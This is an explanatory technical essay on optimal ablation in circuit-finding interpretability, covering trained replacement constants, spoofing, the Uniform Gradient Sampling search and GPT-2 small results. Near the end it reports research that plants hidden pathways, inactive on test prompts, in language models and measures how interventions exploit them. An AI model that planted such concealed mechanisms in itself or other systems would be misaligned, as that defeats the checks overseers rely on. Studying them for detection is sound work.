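This is also the mutual information between z and the model's answer, or how much learning z reduces uncertainty about the answer. Learning whether z is 0 or 8 provides 0.562 nats of information in total, so most of that information affects the answer. No total ablation can preserve it.

In this example, some value of a produces exactly the right compromise, but a transformer may have no such value. In that case, Δ_opt also includes some harm from the constant itself.

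Li and Janson suggest a variant that trains k constants and uses whichever works best on each prompt. With two constants, 0 and 8, the loss in this example falls to zero, which shows that the component only sorts prompts into two classes. This is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the prompt. Another variant tests whether the relevant information lies in one subspace of a component's output by keeping the part inside that subspace and replacing the rest with an optimal constant.

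### Training the constants

There is no formula for a* in a transformer, so Li and Janson approximate it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean over the task. At each step they run both the full model and the ablated model on a batch of prompts, compute the loss between the two sets of predictions, and adjust the constants to reduce it. The model's weights never change. In the worked example, the gradient at the mean is 0.119 − 0.259 = −0.14, so gradient descent raises a from 2 towards 2.95.

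That example has a single minimum, but a transformer's loss may have several, and training may not reach the lowest one. The learned constants therefore approximate a*, and a measured score is an estimate of Δ_opt. Starting the constants at the mean gives some protection against a poor result, since successful training can only improve on the mean.

When Li and Janson ablate one component at a time, they train a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and a single constant for all later positions. They share a constant across the later positions because some prompts don't reach them. If only one prompt in the dataset has a 20th token, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own value, and using it would reveal the prompt.

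The first position is not ablated. It holds the same padding token for every prompt, and a transformer's tokens cannot receive information from later positions, so no component's output there depends on the prompt and there is no information to remove. Attention heads may also attend to this position when nothing else in the prompt gives a strong signal, which makes it more like a fixed part of the architecture than part of the input.

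In the circuit experiments, each component had one trained constant, shared across all positions after the first. Training started from the mean over positions after the ninth, because early positions can have peculiar effects. Sharing one constant was a deliberate handicap, since the other ablation methods still used different values at different positions. The theorem therefore did not guarantee that optimal ablation would beat them.

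Constants that ignore position also work on prompts that can't easily be paired with a similar prompt whose words line up position by position. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position. Reversing the order of two directions, such as "make a left turn, then walk forward one block", puts different words at most positions. Li and Janson expect such cases to be common once researchers move from artificial prompts to ordinary text.

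All ablated edges out of a component share the same constant. Separate constants for each edge would still carry no information about the prompt, but Li and Janson worried that so many extra values might increase the model's capacity to compute. Sharing one constant also makes ablating all the edges out of a component equivalent to ablating the component.

The number of trained values also depends on where the constant enters. Each attention head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix then maps into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Li and Janson replace the 64 numbers, so the constant cannot write anything to the stream that the head itself could not. The total for the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks and the input is

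144 × 64 + 12 × 768 + 768 = 19,200

With one constant per edge, the 29,592 edges that start at a head would need 64 values each, and the other 2,899 would need 768:

29,592 × 64 + 2,899 × 768 = 4,120,320

That is about 215 times as many. The smaller set has 19,200 adjustable numbers, which is under 0.02% of the more than 100 million parameters in GPT-2 small but still a lot for a task as narrow as choosing between two names.

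The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated. If two heads usually counteract each other, the best constant for one depends on whether the other is also ablated. Li and Janson therefore train a new set of constants jointly for each finished circuit before scoring it, using 10,000 batches and a learning rate of 0.002. They do this even when the search already trained constants, so that they score every search method the same way. Zhang and colleagues also fit the constants jointly for each circuit.

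### Matching the model or matching the labels

Gradient descent can also train the constants so that the ablated model predicts the correct answers, and the result may be quite different. Mueller and colleagues did this for the MIB benchmark. They started from the task mean, as Li and Janson did, but minimised the cross-entropy loss on the task data. This loss is the negative log of the probability that the ablated model gives to the correct token.

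In the worked example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" on all the prompts with z = 8 and a third of those with z = 0, which together make up half of all prompts. The full model is then confidently wrong on a quarter of all prompts. The constant that minimises cross-entropy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so a = 4.

| | Full model | a ≈ 2.95 (matches the model) | a = 4 (matches the labels) |
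|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.018 or 0.982 | 0.259 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy with the labels | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The model scores better against the labels when it loses its only source of information, because it stops being overconfident. But the label-trained constant matches the full model less closely than the plain mean does, which had a KL divergence of 0.55. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only the loss that the constants minimise.

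The two objectives would be nearly equivalent if the model's predictions were close to the true probabilities. The expected cross-entropy of any model M is

a constant + average over x of D( ρ(x) ‖ M(x) )

where ρ(x) is the true distribution of the next token. If the full model matched ρ, training on labels and training on its predictions would have the same goal. Li and Janson point out that GPT-2 is not that accurate. Larger language models have a cross-entropy more than 1 nat lower, so GPT-2's average divergence from ρ must be at least 1.

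They also describe a model that finds a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. An explanation that left out the noise would be perfectly good when judged against the labels, but it would not describe what the model does. Matching the model is therefore the more suitable objective for testing faithfulness. Constants trained on the labels are better suited to finding which components help with the task.

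Mueller and colleagues used another procedure for MIB, training a constant for each component separately, with the rest of the model intact, for up to 1,000 steps. They then used these constants to estimate the importance of edges by attribution patching. They chose this procedure because training the constants jointly with a circuit would have taken too much compute, but even this was too slow for their larger models. MIB's results for optimal ablation are therefore only indirect evidence about constants trained jointly to match the model.

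### Precursors in pruning and masking

Before optimal ablation, researchers had trained constants to stand in for missing parts of a network, mostly for other purposes such as pruning, which makes networks smaller and faster. Pruning methods commonly removed the parts of a network with the smallest values, on the assumption that they matter least. Ye, Lu and colleagues objected to this practice in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018). They trained image-processing networks so that some channels (groups of related outputs) were forced to become constant. If a channel always outputs c, and the next layer computes w·c + b from it, the pruned network can drop the channel and use w·c + b as that layer's new bias.

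Some pruning methods also replace block outputs with trained constants. They change each block's output from z to γz + β and push γ towards zero during training, so only the constant β remains when γ reaches zero. This procedure is very close to optimal ablation, but pruning aims to produce a good small network and can retrain the remaining weights to do so. Optimal ablation must keep those weights fixed because it is meant to explain the original network.

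Learned input masks are closer in purpose. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, wanted to know which words a language model uses. Their method, DiffMask, hides as many input tokens as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. They argued that replacing a token's vector with zeros wrongly assumes that zero carries no information, so they trained a baseline vector b to use in its place:

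masked input i = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b

where xᵢ is the token's vector and zᵢ is 1 to keep the token or 0 to hide it. This has the same form as the formula for ablating edges. A second version of DiffMask masks hidden states inside the model, with a separate baseline for each layer.

Li and Janson say that their method is fundamentally different from DiffMask because DiffMask trains a new baseline for every input, which could then carry information about the hidden tokens. But the main objective in the DiffMask paper optimises the baseline b over the whole dataset. DiffMask is still not a total ablation, because a small classifier reads the model's hidden states to decide which tokens to hide. The pattern of hidden tokens can therefore carry information about them. Li and Janson make this objection to a later masking method with a shared baseline, and it also applies to DiffMask. In the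 worked example, a classifier could hide the component only when its output is 0 and use a baseline of 0. This would hide the component on three quarters of prompts with no loss, compared with a loss of 0.48 for the best total ablation.

De Cao and colleagues let the mask depend on the hidden states to avoid "hindsight bias", the mistake of concluding that a model ignores an input because removing it leaves the answer unchanged. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contained more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input kept a single 8, since that alone produced the same answer. But the network was more than 99% accurate, so it must have been counting both digits. They hoped that predicting the mask from the hidden states would hide only what the model had already identified as irrelevant. Optimal ablation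 has no such safeguard, so searching for the smallest circuit with a low Δ_opt could lead to the same kind of mistake.

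## Whether the extra loss under other rules is an artifact

Zero, mean and resample ablation usually give a larger loss gap than optimal ablation. The optimality theorem guarantees that they cannot give a smaller one when all the methods have the same freedom across token positions, but it leaves open what the extra loss means. Li and Janson argue that it is an artifact. Their argument has four steps:

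1. A component's importance to a task is the difference between the full model's performance and the best performance possible without the component.
2. Every total ablation removes the same information, namely everything that the component's output reveals about the prompt.
3. If two total ablations of one component give different losses, missing information cannot explain the difference, so the replacement values must.
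4. Any loss above Δ_opt is therefore due to the replacement values and is not part of the component's importance.

### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement value can raise the loss in two ways. Deletion is the loss from removing information that later computation would have used. Spoofing is the loss from the information the replacement value adds. That information may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may contradict information from components that still work normally. The contradiction can push later layers into states that never occurred in training, where nothing ensures a sensible output.

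In an IOI prompt that repeats "John", one head's output might normally mark John as the repeated name, while the replacement value marks Scott. If no other component carries this information, the model handles the prompt as if Scott were the repeated name. But if another head still marks John, later layers receive conflicting information about which name is repeated, a conflict that no IOI prompt would produce.

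Losing information is not the same as receiving the wrong information. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the two labels probabilities of (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for x′. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence from the correct output of

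1 · log(1 / 0.5) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The paper prints log 0.5, which has the wrong sign. If the component's value for x′ is used in a run on x, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0 and the loss is infinite. Resampling picks one of the two values at random, so this happens on half of all runs. Its average loss is therefore also infinite, even though resampling removes no more information than using a constant does.

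The loss is infinite only if the classifier is completely certain. In the previous section's worked example, where the model was nearly certain, the loss from resampling was 1.45 and the loss from the best constant was 0.48.

### Ablating one component at a time

Li and Janson measured these differences in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time and recorded the loss gap in KL divergence. In the table, "counterfactual" means values from a twin prompt with random distinct names, and "counterfactual mean" means averages over such prompts. The third column gives the gap under optimal ablation as a percentage of the gap under each rule, for the median component.

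| Replacement value | Mean gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By the four-step argument, spoofing makes up 89% of the median component's gap under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. The theorem guarantees that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of the four methods, so only the size of the differences is informative.

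Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as their baseline. It replaces a component's value with its value on a related prompt that shares most of the original's tokens, so the replacement should rarely conflict with the rest of the model. This makes it the best of the older estimates of deletion. Optimal ablation produces the ranking of components closest to that baseline, even though it finds its values by gradient descent instead of taking them from a related prompt. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the learned constants do not produce an arbitrary ranking.

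The rank correlation is not evidence that the methods give the right sizes, because it would be the same if every optimal gap were ten times smaller. The mean gap is 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation, but the median ratio of optimal to counterfactual gap is close to 1. The methods must therefore disagree most about the components with large counterfactual gaps. Half of the components have an optimal gap of at least 88.9% of their counterfactual gap. Because the total optimal gap is small, that half can account for at most 13% of the total counterfactual gap. The other half accounts for at least 87%, and its combined optimal gap is at most 12% of its combined counterfactual gap.

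Counterfactual ablation may mostly measure spoofing in these components, an explanation of the kind Li and Janson favour when they compare the two methods on whole circuits. Alternatively, the learned constants may understate how much the model depends on these components. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, counterfactual ablation is also a worse reference than its use in the comparison implies.

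Comparing optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation also cannot reveal an error that both methods share. For example, neither removes the part of a component's contribution that is the same on every IOI prompt.

### Different rules, different questions

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation rule is part of the definition of the task, so a set of prompts has no single correct circuit. For example, zero ablation requires an IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name, but mean ablation over IOI prompts does not.

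Suppose that a head adds the same vector on every IOI prompt, and that this vector raises the total probability of names from 0.1 to 0.9. Mean and optimal ablation both leave the vector in place, so their loss gap is zero. Zero ablation removes it, and the gap is

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

The head's output carries no information about which IOI prompt the model is given, so by the four-step argument the whole 1.76 is spoofing. But if the question is why GPT-2 predicts a name at all, the 1.76 is exactly the head's contribution. Some of the extra loss under zero ablation therefore measures what the head contributes to predicting any name, which is a different question from how the model tells IOI prompts apart.

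Optimal ablation can also address that question if the prompts change. When half of the prompts are ordinary text on which the head is inactive, its output varies, so no single constant suits both halves and Δ_opt rises above zero. The researcher still has to decide what the component's absence should include, and with optimal ablation makes that decision by choosing the prompts.

This objection is much weaker against the comparison with mean and resample ablation. All three methods keep whatever is constant across the prompts, so when they use the same prompts, a difference in what they remove cannot explain the difference in loss.

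Using best performance as the standard is a further choice, however, and it may not reflect what the model actually uses. The three-module model in *Causal Scrubbing* normally relies on M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Optimal ablation of M2 would find a value at or near zero, and the loss gap would be small. That correctly answers Li and Janson's question, since the model can do almost as well without M2, but it would be wrong to conclude that M2 plays no part in the normal computation.

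*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which breaks a network's weight matrices into simpler parts, uses a stricter standard than optimal ablation. A part is unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same however much of it is removed, alone or along with other unimportant parts. Optimal ablation requires only one harmless replacement value, so a component that has one may still count as important under the stricter standard.

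Even a perfect measurement of the loss without a component would give only its net effect, because other components respond to its absence, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, traced much of this response to components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions, selected for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, 68 responded reliably to changes in that signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The response was close to linear, so weakening the signal weakened the opposition roughly in proportion. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded in the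 same way, and all seven opposed the signal being changed.

If a component adds 4 to a logit difference and a counterweight subtracts 1.5 in response, removing the component lowers the logit difference by only 2.5. That figure is right for predicting how the model will perform without the component, but it understates how much the component itself contributes.

### What the minimum contains

The third step of the argument is sound, but the conclusion needs something more, which is that the best replacement value adds as little as possible of its own. We can write the loss for a constant a as

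loss = deletion + harm done by a − help given by a

Spoofing describes how a replacement value can harm the model's predictions, but the argument doesn't account for values that improve them. Minimising the loss favours both values that do little harm, as Li and Janson intend, and values that help a lot. Δ_opt can therefore overstate the loss from deleting a component if some harm is unavoidable, or understate it if the constant helps.

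Li and Janson accept that some harm may remain. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, it may have no value that lets the model hedge. Ahmad and colleagues provide a way to quantify this. Their prompts come in pairs, one true and one false, with the same wording apart from one attribute. Let z be a neuron's activation on a prompt, z̃ its activation on the other prompt in the pair, and a the replacement value. The "dose" is

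λ = (2a − z − z̃) / (z − z̃)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with its opposite. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs of prompts, using 5.5 in place of a learned constant.

| Prompt | Normal activation | Dose with zero | Dose with 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, true | 6 | −2 | 0.75 |
| Pair 1, false | 2 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Pair 2, true | 9 | −3.5 | −0.75 |
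| Pair 2, false | 5 | 3.5 | 0.75 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statements and amplifies it on the false ones, so it does not remove the signal on any of these prompts. The constant does much better, but it still supplies three quarters of the opposite signal on half of the prompts. A value of 4 would be neutral for the first pair and 7 for the second, so no single constant is neutral for both.

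*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) provides evidence that a replacement can help a circuit. With only the circuit left running, the model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases when zeros replaced everything else and in 3% when resampled values did. The 30-point difference need not all come from spoofing by the resampled values, because zeros also delete the components that oppose the prediction, which can raise the predicted token's logit above its level in the intact model. Zeros gave the circuit its highest score of the replacements tested and, for this reason, were the least informative. KL divergence would penalise some of this effect because it treats overshooting as an error, but it would not penalise a replacement that restored the original prediction by another route.

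### An older dispute about removing inputs

Researchers faced a similar problem when measuring how much a model relies on one of its inputs. Li and Janson review three approaches from this literature, each with a different weakness. Suppose a model predicts house prices from several inputs, including floor area in both square metres and square feet, but uses only the figure in square metres.

Marginal replacement takes the square-metre figure from another house chosen at random and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The predictions get worse, which correctly shows that the model relies on this input. But the inputs may then describe a house of 50 square metres and 2,000 square feet. Nothing in training determined how the model should handle such a house, so the size of the error may mean little.

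Conditional replacement avoids impossible houses by drawing a value that fits the other inputs. Here the area in square feet determines the area in square metres, so the replacement equals the original and the predictions stay the same. The input then looks irrelevant even though the model depends on it. Conditional values are also hard to generate for realistic data. For images, researchers have approximated them by predicting a pixel from the surrounding patch or by using a separate generative model.

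The third approach is to retrain the model without the input. The new model would learn to use square feet and predict just as well. This shows that the data contain the same information in another input, but not which input the original model uses.

Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a network layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. A replacement value consistent with those neurons would be nearly identical to the original, so the ablation would remove almost no information. To delete a component's information without changing the weights, a researcher therefore has to accept combinations of values that the network never produces.

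### What "off-distribution" means inside a network

Li and Janson answer the objection that optimal ablation takes the model off-distribution by noting that almost any intervention on an internal component does so, including resampling. They doubt that the term is even useful for internal components, and propose judging a replacement value by its effect on later computation. An unusual value does no harm if later layers process it as they would the original. An ordinary value can still spoof, as in the two-input classifier, where the inserted value is exactly what the component outputs on x′.

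Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) support the first part of this answer with a geometrical argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r, an intervention can combine the horizontal coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r). Both coordinates occur in ordinary states, but the combined state (r, r) is √2 · r from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produce states that diverge from ordinary ones in practice. They agree that this divergence can be harmless, for example when the next weight matrix maps the change to zero.

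They differ from Li and Janson on how to recognise harm. In one of their examples, a small network assigns a state to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Ordinary class A states activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and class B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state should turn it into a class A state, and the network's output does become "A". For one of the two class B states, however, this happens only because unit 3 is active. That unit is inactive on every ordinary input of either class, so the correct output comes from a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

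This matters for optimal ablation because Δ depends only on the final prediction. Li and Janson's criterion is stricter than their measurement, since it requires later computation to process the replacement as it would the original, which equal predictions do not establish. A circuit is a claim about a network's intermediate layers, and Grant and colleagues note that a change can be harmful to such a claim even if it is harmless to a claim about the network's overall output.

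They also describe changes that have no visible effect in some contexts but alter the answer in others. In an extended version of the small network, an extra context signal can make the network answer "C". On ordinary states the signal must be at least 1 to do this, but after the intervention any value above 0.75 is enough. Learned constants could have a similar hidden drawback, because they are only tested during training on prompts from one task.

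The training objective doesn't keep a* close to the component's real outputs, so training can move a head's constant any distance from the mean within the subspace the head can write to. Zhang and colleagues also selected their constants for the lowest KL divergence on held-out prompts, with no term for distance. An unusual value isn't necessarily a fault. In the worked example in the previous section, the optimum was about 2.95 for a component that only outputs 0 or 8, and it worked because it made the model hedge. A large distance would be more worrying if it came with a state in later layers that no real prompt produces.

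### How far learned constants lie from real activations

No published work appears to measure this distance, though doing so would not be difficult. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for three other interventions on the language model Gemma 3: steering, patching and adding noise. Cosine similarity between the altered and normal activations stayed above 0.99, and the ratio of their lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. These differences are about as large as those among ordinary activations. The shifts were just as large at a neighbouring token position where the interventions had a very different effect, so general disruption could not explain the results.

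*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates a similar check. It uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the component's ordinary outputs and Σ is their covariance, so that a given shift counts for more in a direction where the outputs rarely vary. By default, the library flags values with D above 2, and treats a flagged value as suspect if it also has a large effect on the result.

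This check would need changes to work for learned constants. The average of D² over a component's own outputs equals the number of dimensions, so a typical output of a 64-dimensional head has a distance of about 8, and a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. But the mean always has a distance of zero, even for a head that only outputs v or −v and never anything near its mean. Measuring the distance to the nearest real output would reveal that problem.

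Distance alone probably can't settle whether the constants produce their low losses legitimately. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

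They then tested whether distance from ordinary activations could identify those cases. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a success through a hidden pathway lies farther away than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the hidden-pathway successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can alter the decision after a small, typical-looking change, while the model's real mechanism often needs a larger one.

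Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced the activations of later neurons back into the ranges seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

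The same experiments suggest that training an intervention adds its own risk. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction inside the model such that swapping the values along it between two prompts swaps the answers. Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with hidden pathways visible in individual neurons, and 81–100% of its successes depended on those pathways. On a subject–verb agreement task, the figure was 0.2–7% in GPT-2 small and 17–76% in the larger models.

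Planted pathways show what an optimiser can exploit, but they don't measure how often real models contain something to exploit. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such neurons when the search could not use the most obvious directions. These figures may be too low, since the same check detected at most 2.6% of known cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

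Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation. Its constants have less freedom than a swap between prompts because they cannot depend on the prompt, but gradient descent similarly chooses them for their effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers to the training objective, a remedy that might also work for optimal ablation. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that ran through visible hidden pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Adding this penalty to optimal ablation would raise Δ_opt, and the size of the increase would indicate how much of the low loss depends on unusual states in later layers.

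## Finding circuits while training the constants

Searching for a circuit with optimal ablation is harder than scoring a finished one, because the best constants and the best choice of which edges to keep depend on each other.

This rules out two usual search methods. ACDC would have to retrain the constants every time it tested an edge. At 10,000 training batches per circuit, a single pass over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take about 325 million batches. Edge attribution patching needs the replacement values before it can rank the edges, but the best values depend on which edges the ranking selects. Li and Janson therefore ran both methods with counterfactual ablation, then trained constants for the resulting circuits.

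Learned masks don't have this problem, since gradient descent can adjust the mask and the constants at the same time. Li and Janson tried an existing mask method called HardConcrete sampling and their own method, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS).

### How Uniform Gradient Sampling works

UGS gives each edge k a probability θₖ of belonging to the best circuit. It looks for the probabilities that minimise

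f(θ) = average over prompts x and sampled circuits C of [ D( M(x) ‖ M_C(x) ) + R(C) ]

where R(C) is a penalty on the size of the circuit. The gradient for one edge has a simple meaning:

∂f/∂θₖ = average of [ loss with edge k kept − loss with edge k ablated ]

Here "loss" includes the penalty, and the average is over the states of all the other edges. Measuring this difference directly takes two runs per edge, or about 65,000 runs for one update on one sampled circuit.

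UGS estimates the difference by ablating edges partially. It replaces the edge's value with a mixture

αₖ · zᵤ + (1 − αₖ) · aᵤ

where zᵤ is the real value, aᵤ is the replacement value and αₖ lies between 0 and 1. If L(α) is the loss at a given mixture, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus

L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(α) dα

The right-hand side is the average slope of L between 0 and 1. The slope at a single α, drawn uniformly from that range, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in loss between keeping and ablating the edge. Suppose L(α) = 0.5(1 − α)². Ablating the edge raises the loss by 0.5, but the slope at α = 1 is zero, which is why basic edge attribution patching fails with KL divergence. The slope at α = 0 is −1, and the average over the range is −0.5, which equals L(1) − L(0).

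UGS is fast because a single backward pass gives the slope for every partially ablated edge, but this relies on an approximation. The slope is derived for the case where only one edge is partially ablated and the others are fully kept or fully ablated. UGS partially ablates many edges at once, on the assumption that they interfere with each other only slightly.

For each run, UGS sets w = θₖ(1 − θₖ) and then draws αₖ as follows:

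- uniformly between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1 (kept), with probability θₖ − w/2
- exactly 0 (ablated), with probability 1 − θₖ − w/2

| θₖ | Partially ablated | Kept | Fully ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.73 | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 98.5% | 0.5% |

Mixing an edge more often improves the estimate for that edge but disturbs the estimates for the others, so UGS mostly mixes edges whose place in the circuit is still uncertain. Every edge starts at θₖ = 0.73. In GPT-2 small, about 6,400 edges are therefore partially ablated at once in the first runs, so the approximation is probably least accurate early in the search.

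UGS also drops any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output. When training ends, it keeps the edges with θₖ above 0.5. Nearly all the probabilities have settled close to 0 or 1 by then, so the exact threshold hardly matters. With HardConcrete sampling, many edges had still not settled after 10,000 batches.

The penalty favours circuits with few edges and few nodes:

R(C) = λ · |C| + γλ · Σ ½ nᵥ · tanh( 2cᵥ / nᵥ )

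where the sum runs over the nodes v, nᵥ is the number of edges attached to v in the full model, and cᵥ is the number of those edges in the circuit. If γ were zero, an edge would be worth keeping only if it lowered the loss by more than λ, which is the same trade-off as ACDC's threshold. The other term adds a surcharge of γλ · sech²(2cᵥ/nᵥ) at each end of an edge. With γ = 0.5, the value Li and Janson generally use, the surcharge is 0.48λ at a node with a tenth of its edges in the circuit, and only 0.04λ at a node with all of them. UGS therefore tends to clear out nodes that the circuit barely uses. Li and Janson wanted this because they hope researchers will eventually combine many circuits into an account of a whole model, and circuits with fewer nodes should interact in simpler ways.

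With optimal ablation, the search also trains the constants, but it updates each constant only on runs in which its edge is fully ablated, because partial ablation would bias it. In the earlier example of a model that answers "yes" with probability σ(z − 4), the best constant was about 2.95. If every run mixed in three quarters of the real value, the best constant would be about 2.6, which works better in the mixture but worse as a full replacement.

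Even with this precaution, the constants have adapted to a long series of sampled circuits, not specifically to the final one. Li and Janson train new constants before scoring, which also corrects for this.

### What the search found in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ran these searches on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks with mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation. On both tasks and with all four types of ablation, UGS achieved a lower loss gap than the other search methods at any given circuit size. On IOI with counterfactual ablation, it found a circuit of 385 edges with a gap of 0.220. ACDC needed about 800 edges to match that gap, and its best circuit of around 385 edges had a gap of about 0.42.

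This advantage comes from judging edges together instead of one by one. Trained constants don't contribute to it, because both methods used counterfactual values. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which mostly ablates edges with zeros, also notes that optimising all the edges jointly tends to outperform heuristic methods.

We can see what the constants contribute by comparing UGS circuits of the same size under different ablation rules. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the gap with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The differences were larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also had the lowest gap on Greater-Than.

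The results against mean ablation and resampling are close to what the optimality theorem predicts, even though the theorem does not strictly apply when one constant is used at all token positions. The 32% advantage over counterfactual ablation is more surprising, because counterfactual values can reveal information about the current prompt and the constants cannot. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing must account for more of the counterfactual gap than of the optimal one. That follows if the constants don't help the circuit themselves, but such help could also produce the lower loss.

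UGS also ran a separate search under each rule, so the comparison is between four different circuits. The circuit found with optimal ablation may have better edges, or only better constants. Scoring one fixed circuit under all four rules would separate these effects.

A check in Li and Janson's control experiment with random circuits gives a partial clue. To save compute, they trained the constants for 200 batches instead of 10,000. The table shows the loss gaps for the UGS circuits.

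| Task and circuit size | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal (200 batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 400–500 edges | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than, 200–300 edges | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

With so little training, optimal ablation was only 8% below counterfactual ablation on IOI, and on Greater-Than it was 38% above. Much of its lead over counterfactual ablation therefore seems to come from training the constants for a long time. Longer training could be removing more interference or adding more help, and we can't tell which from these figures.

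They do help explain the 88% advantage over resampling. Greater-Than has a single prompt template, so a resampled value always comes from the matching word in another sentence. IOI has several templates, and its gap under resampling was more than 30 times larger. Mismatched wording probably causes most of that difference.

### Whether the hand-found circuits were right all along

The hand-traced circuits for these two tasks look poor under the older ablation methods. On IOI, UGS found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-traced one and a loss gap 84–85% lower. On Greater-Than, the gap was 70–84% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the hand-traced one on IOI and 42% better on Greater-Than.

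Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method. The people who traced these circuits understood in detail what each part does, so the circuits presumably contain the components that matter. If the older rules score them badly, spoofing is the likely reason. Optimal ablation removes most of the spoofing and shows that the circuits are "approximately optimal for their size".

However, less spoofing does not necessarily shrink the best circuit's advantage. Suppose a rule gives the hand-found circuit a gap of 1.00 and the best circuit a gap of 0.16. If spoofing contributed 0.10 to both, removing it would leave 0.90 and 0.06, and the best circuit's advantage would grow from 84% to 93%. For the advantage to shrink to 29%, trained constants must reduce the hand-found circuit's gap far more than the best circuit's.

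One possible reason is that UGS had searched for edges that do well under the same old rule that later scored them, so some of those edges may be useful mainly for counteracting that rule's side effects. Nobody selected the hand-found circuits this way. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which fine-tunes models so that smaller circuits suffice for a task, shows how strong such adaptation can be. It ablates edges with values from altered prompts. When mean ablation replaced those values, the accuracy of its Docstring circuits fell to zero in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, although a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. If so, part of the 70–85% advantage under the older rules did not reflect better edges, which supports Li and Janson.

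The constants may also make up for what a circuit lacks. Researchers train them separately for each circuit, so the constants have more to correct in a circuit with more faults. This would shrink the differences between circuits whether or not the circuits contained the right components.

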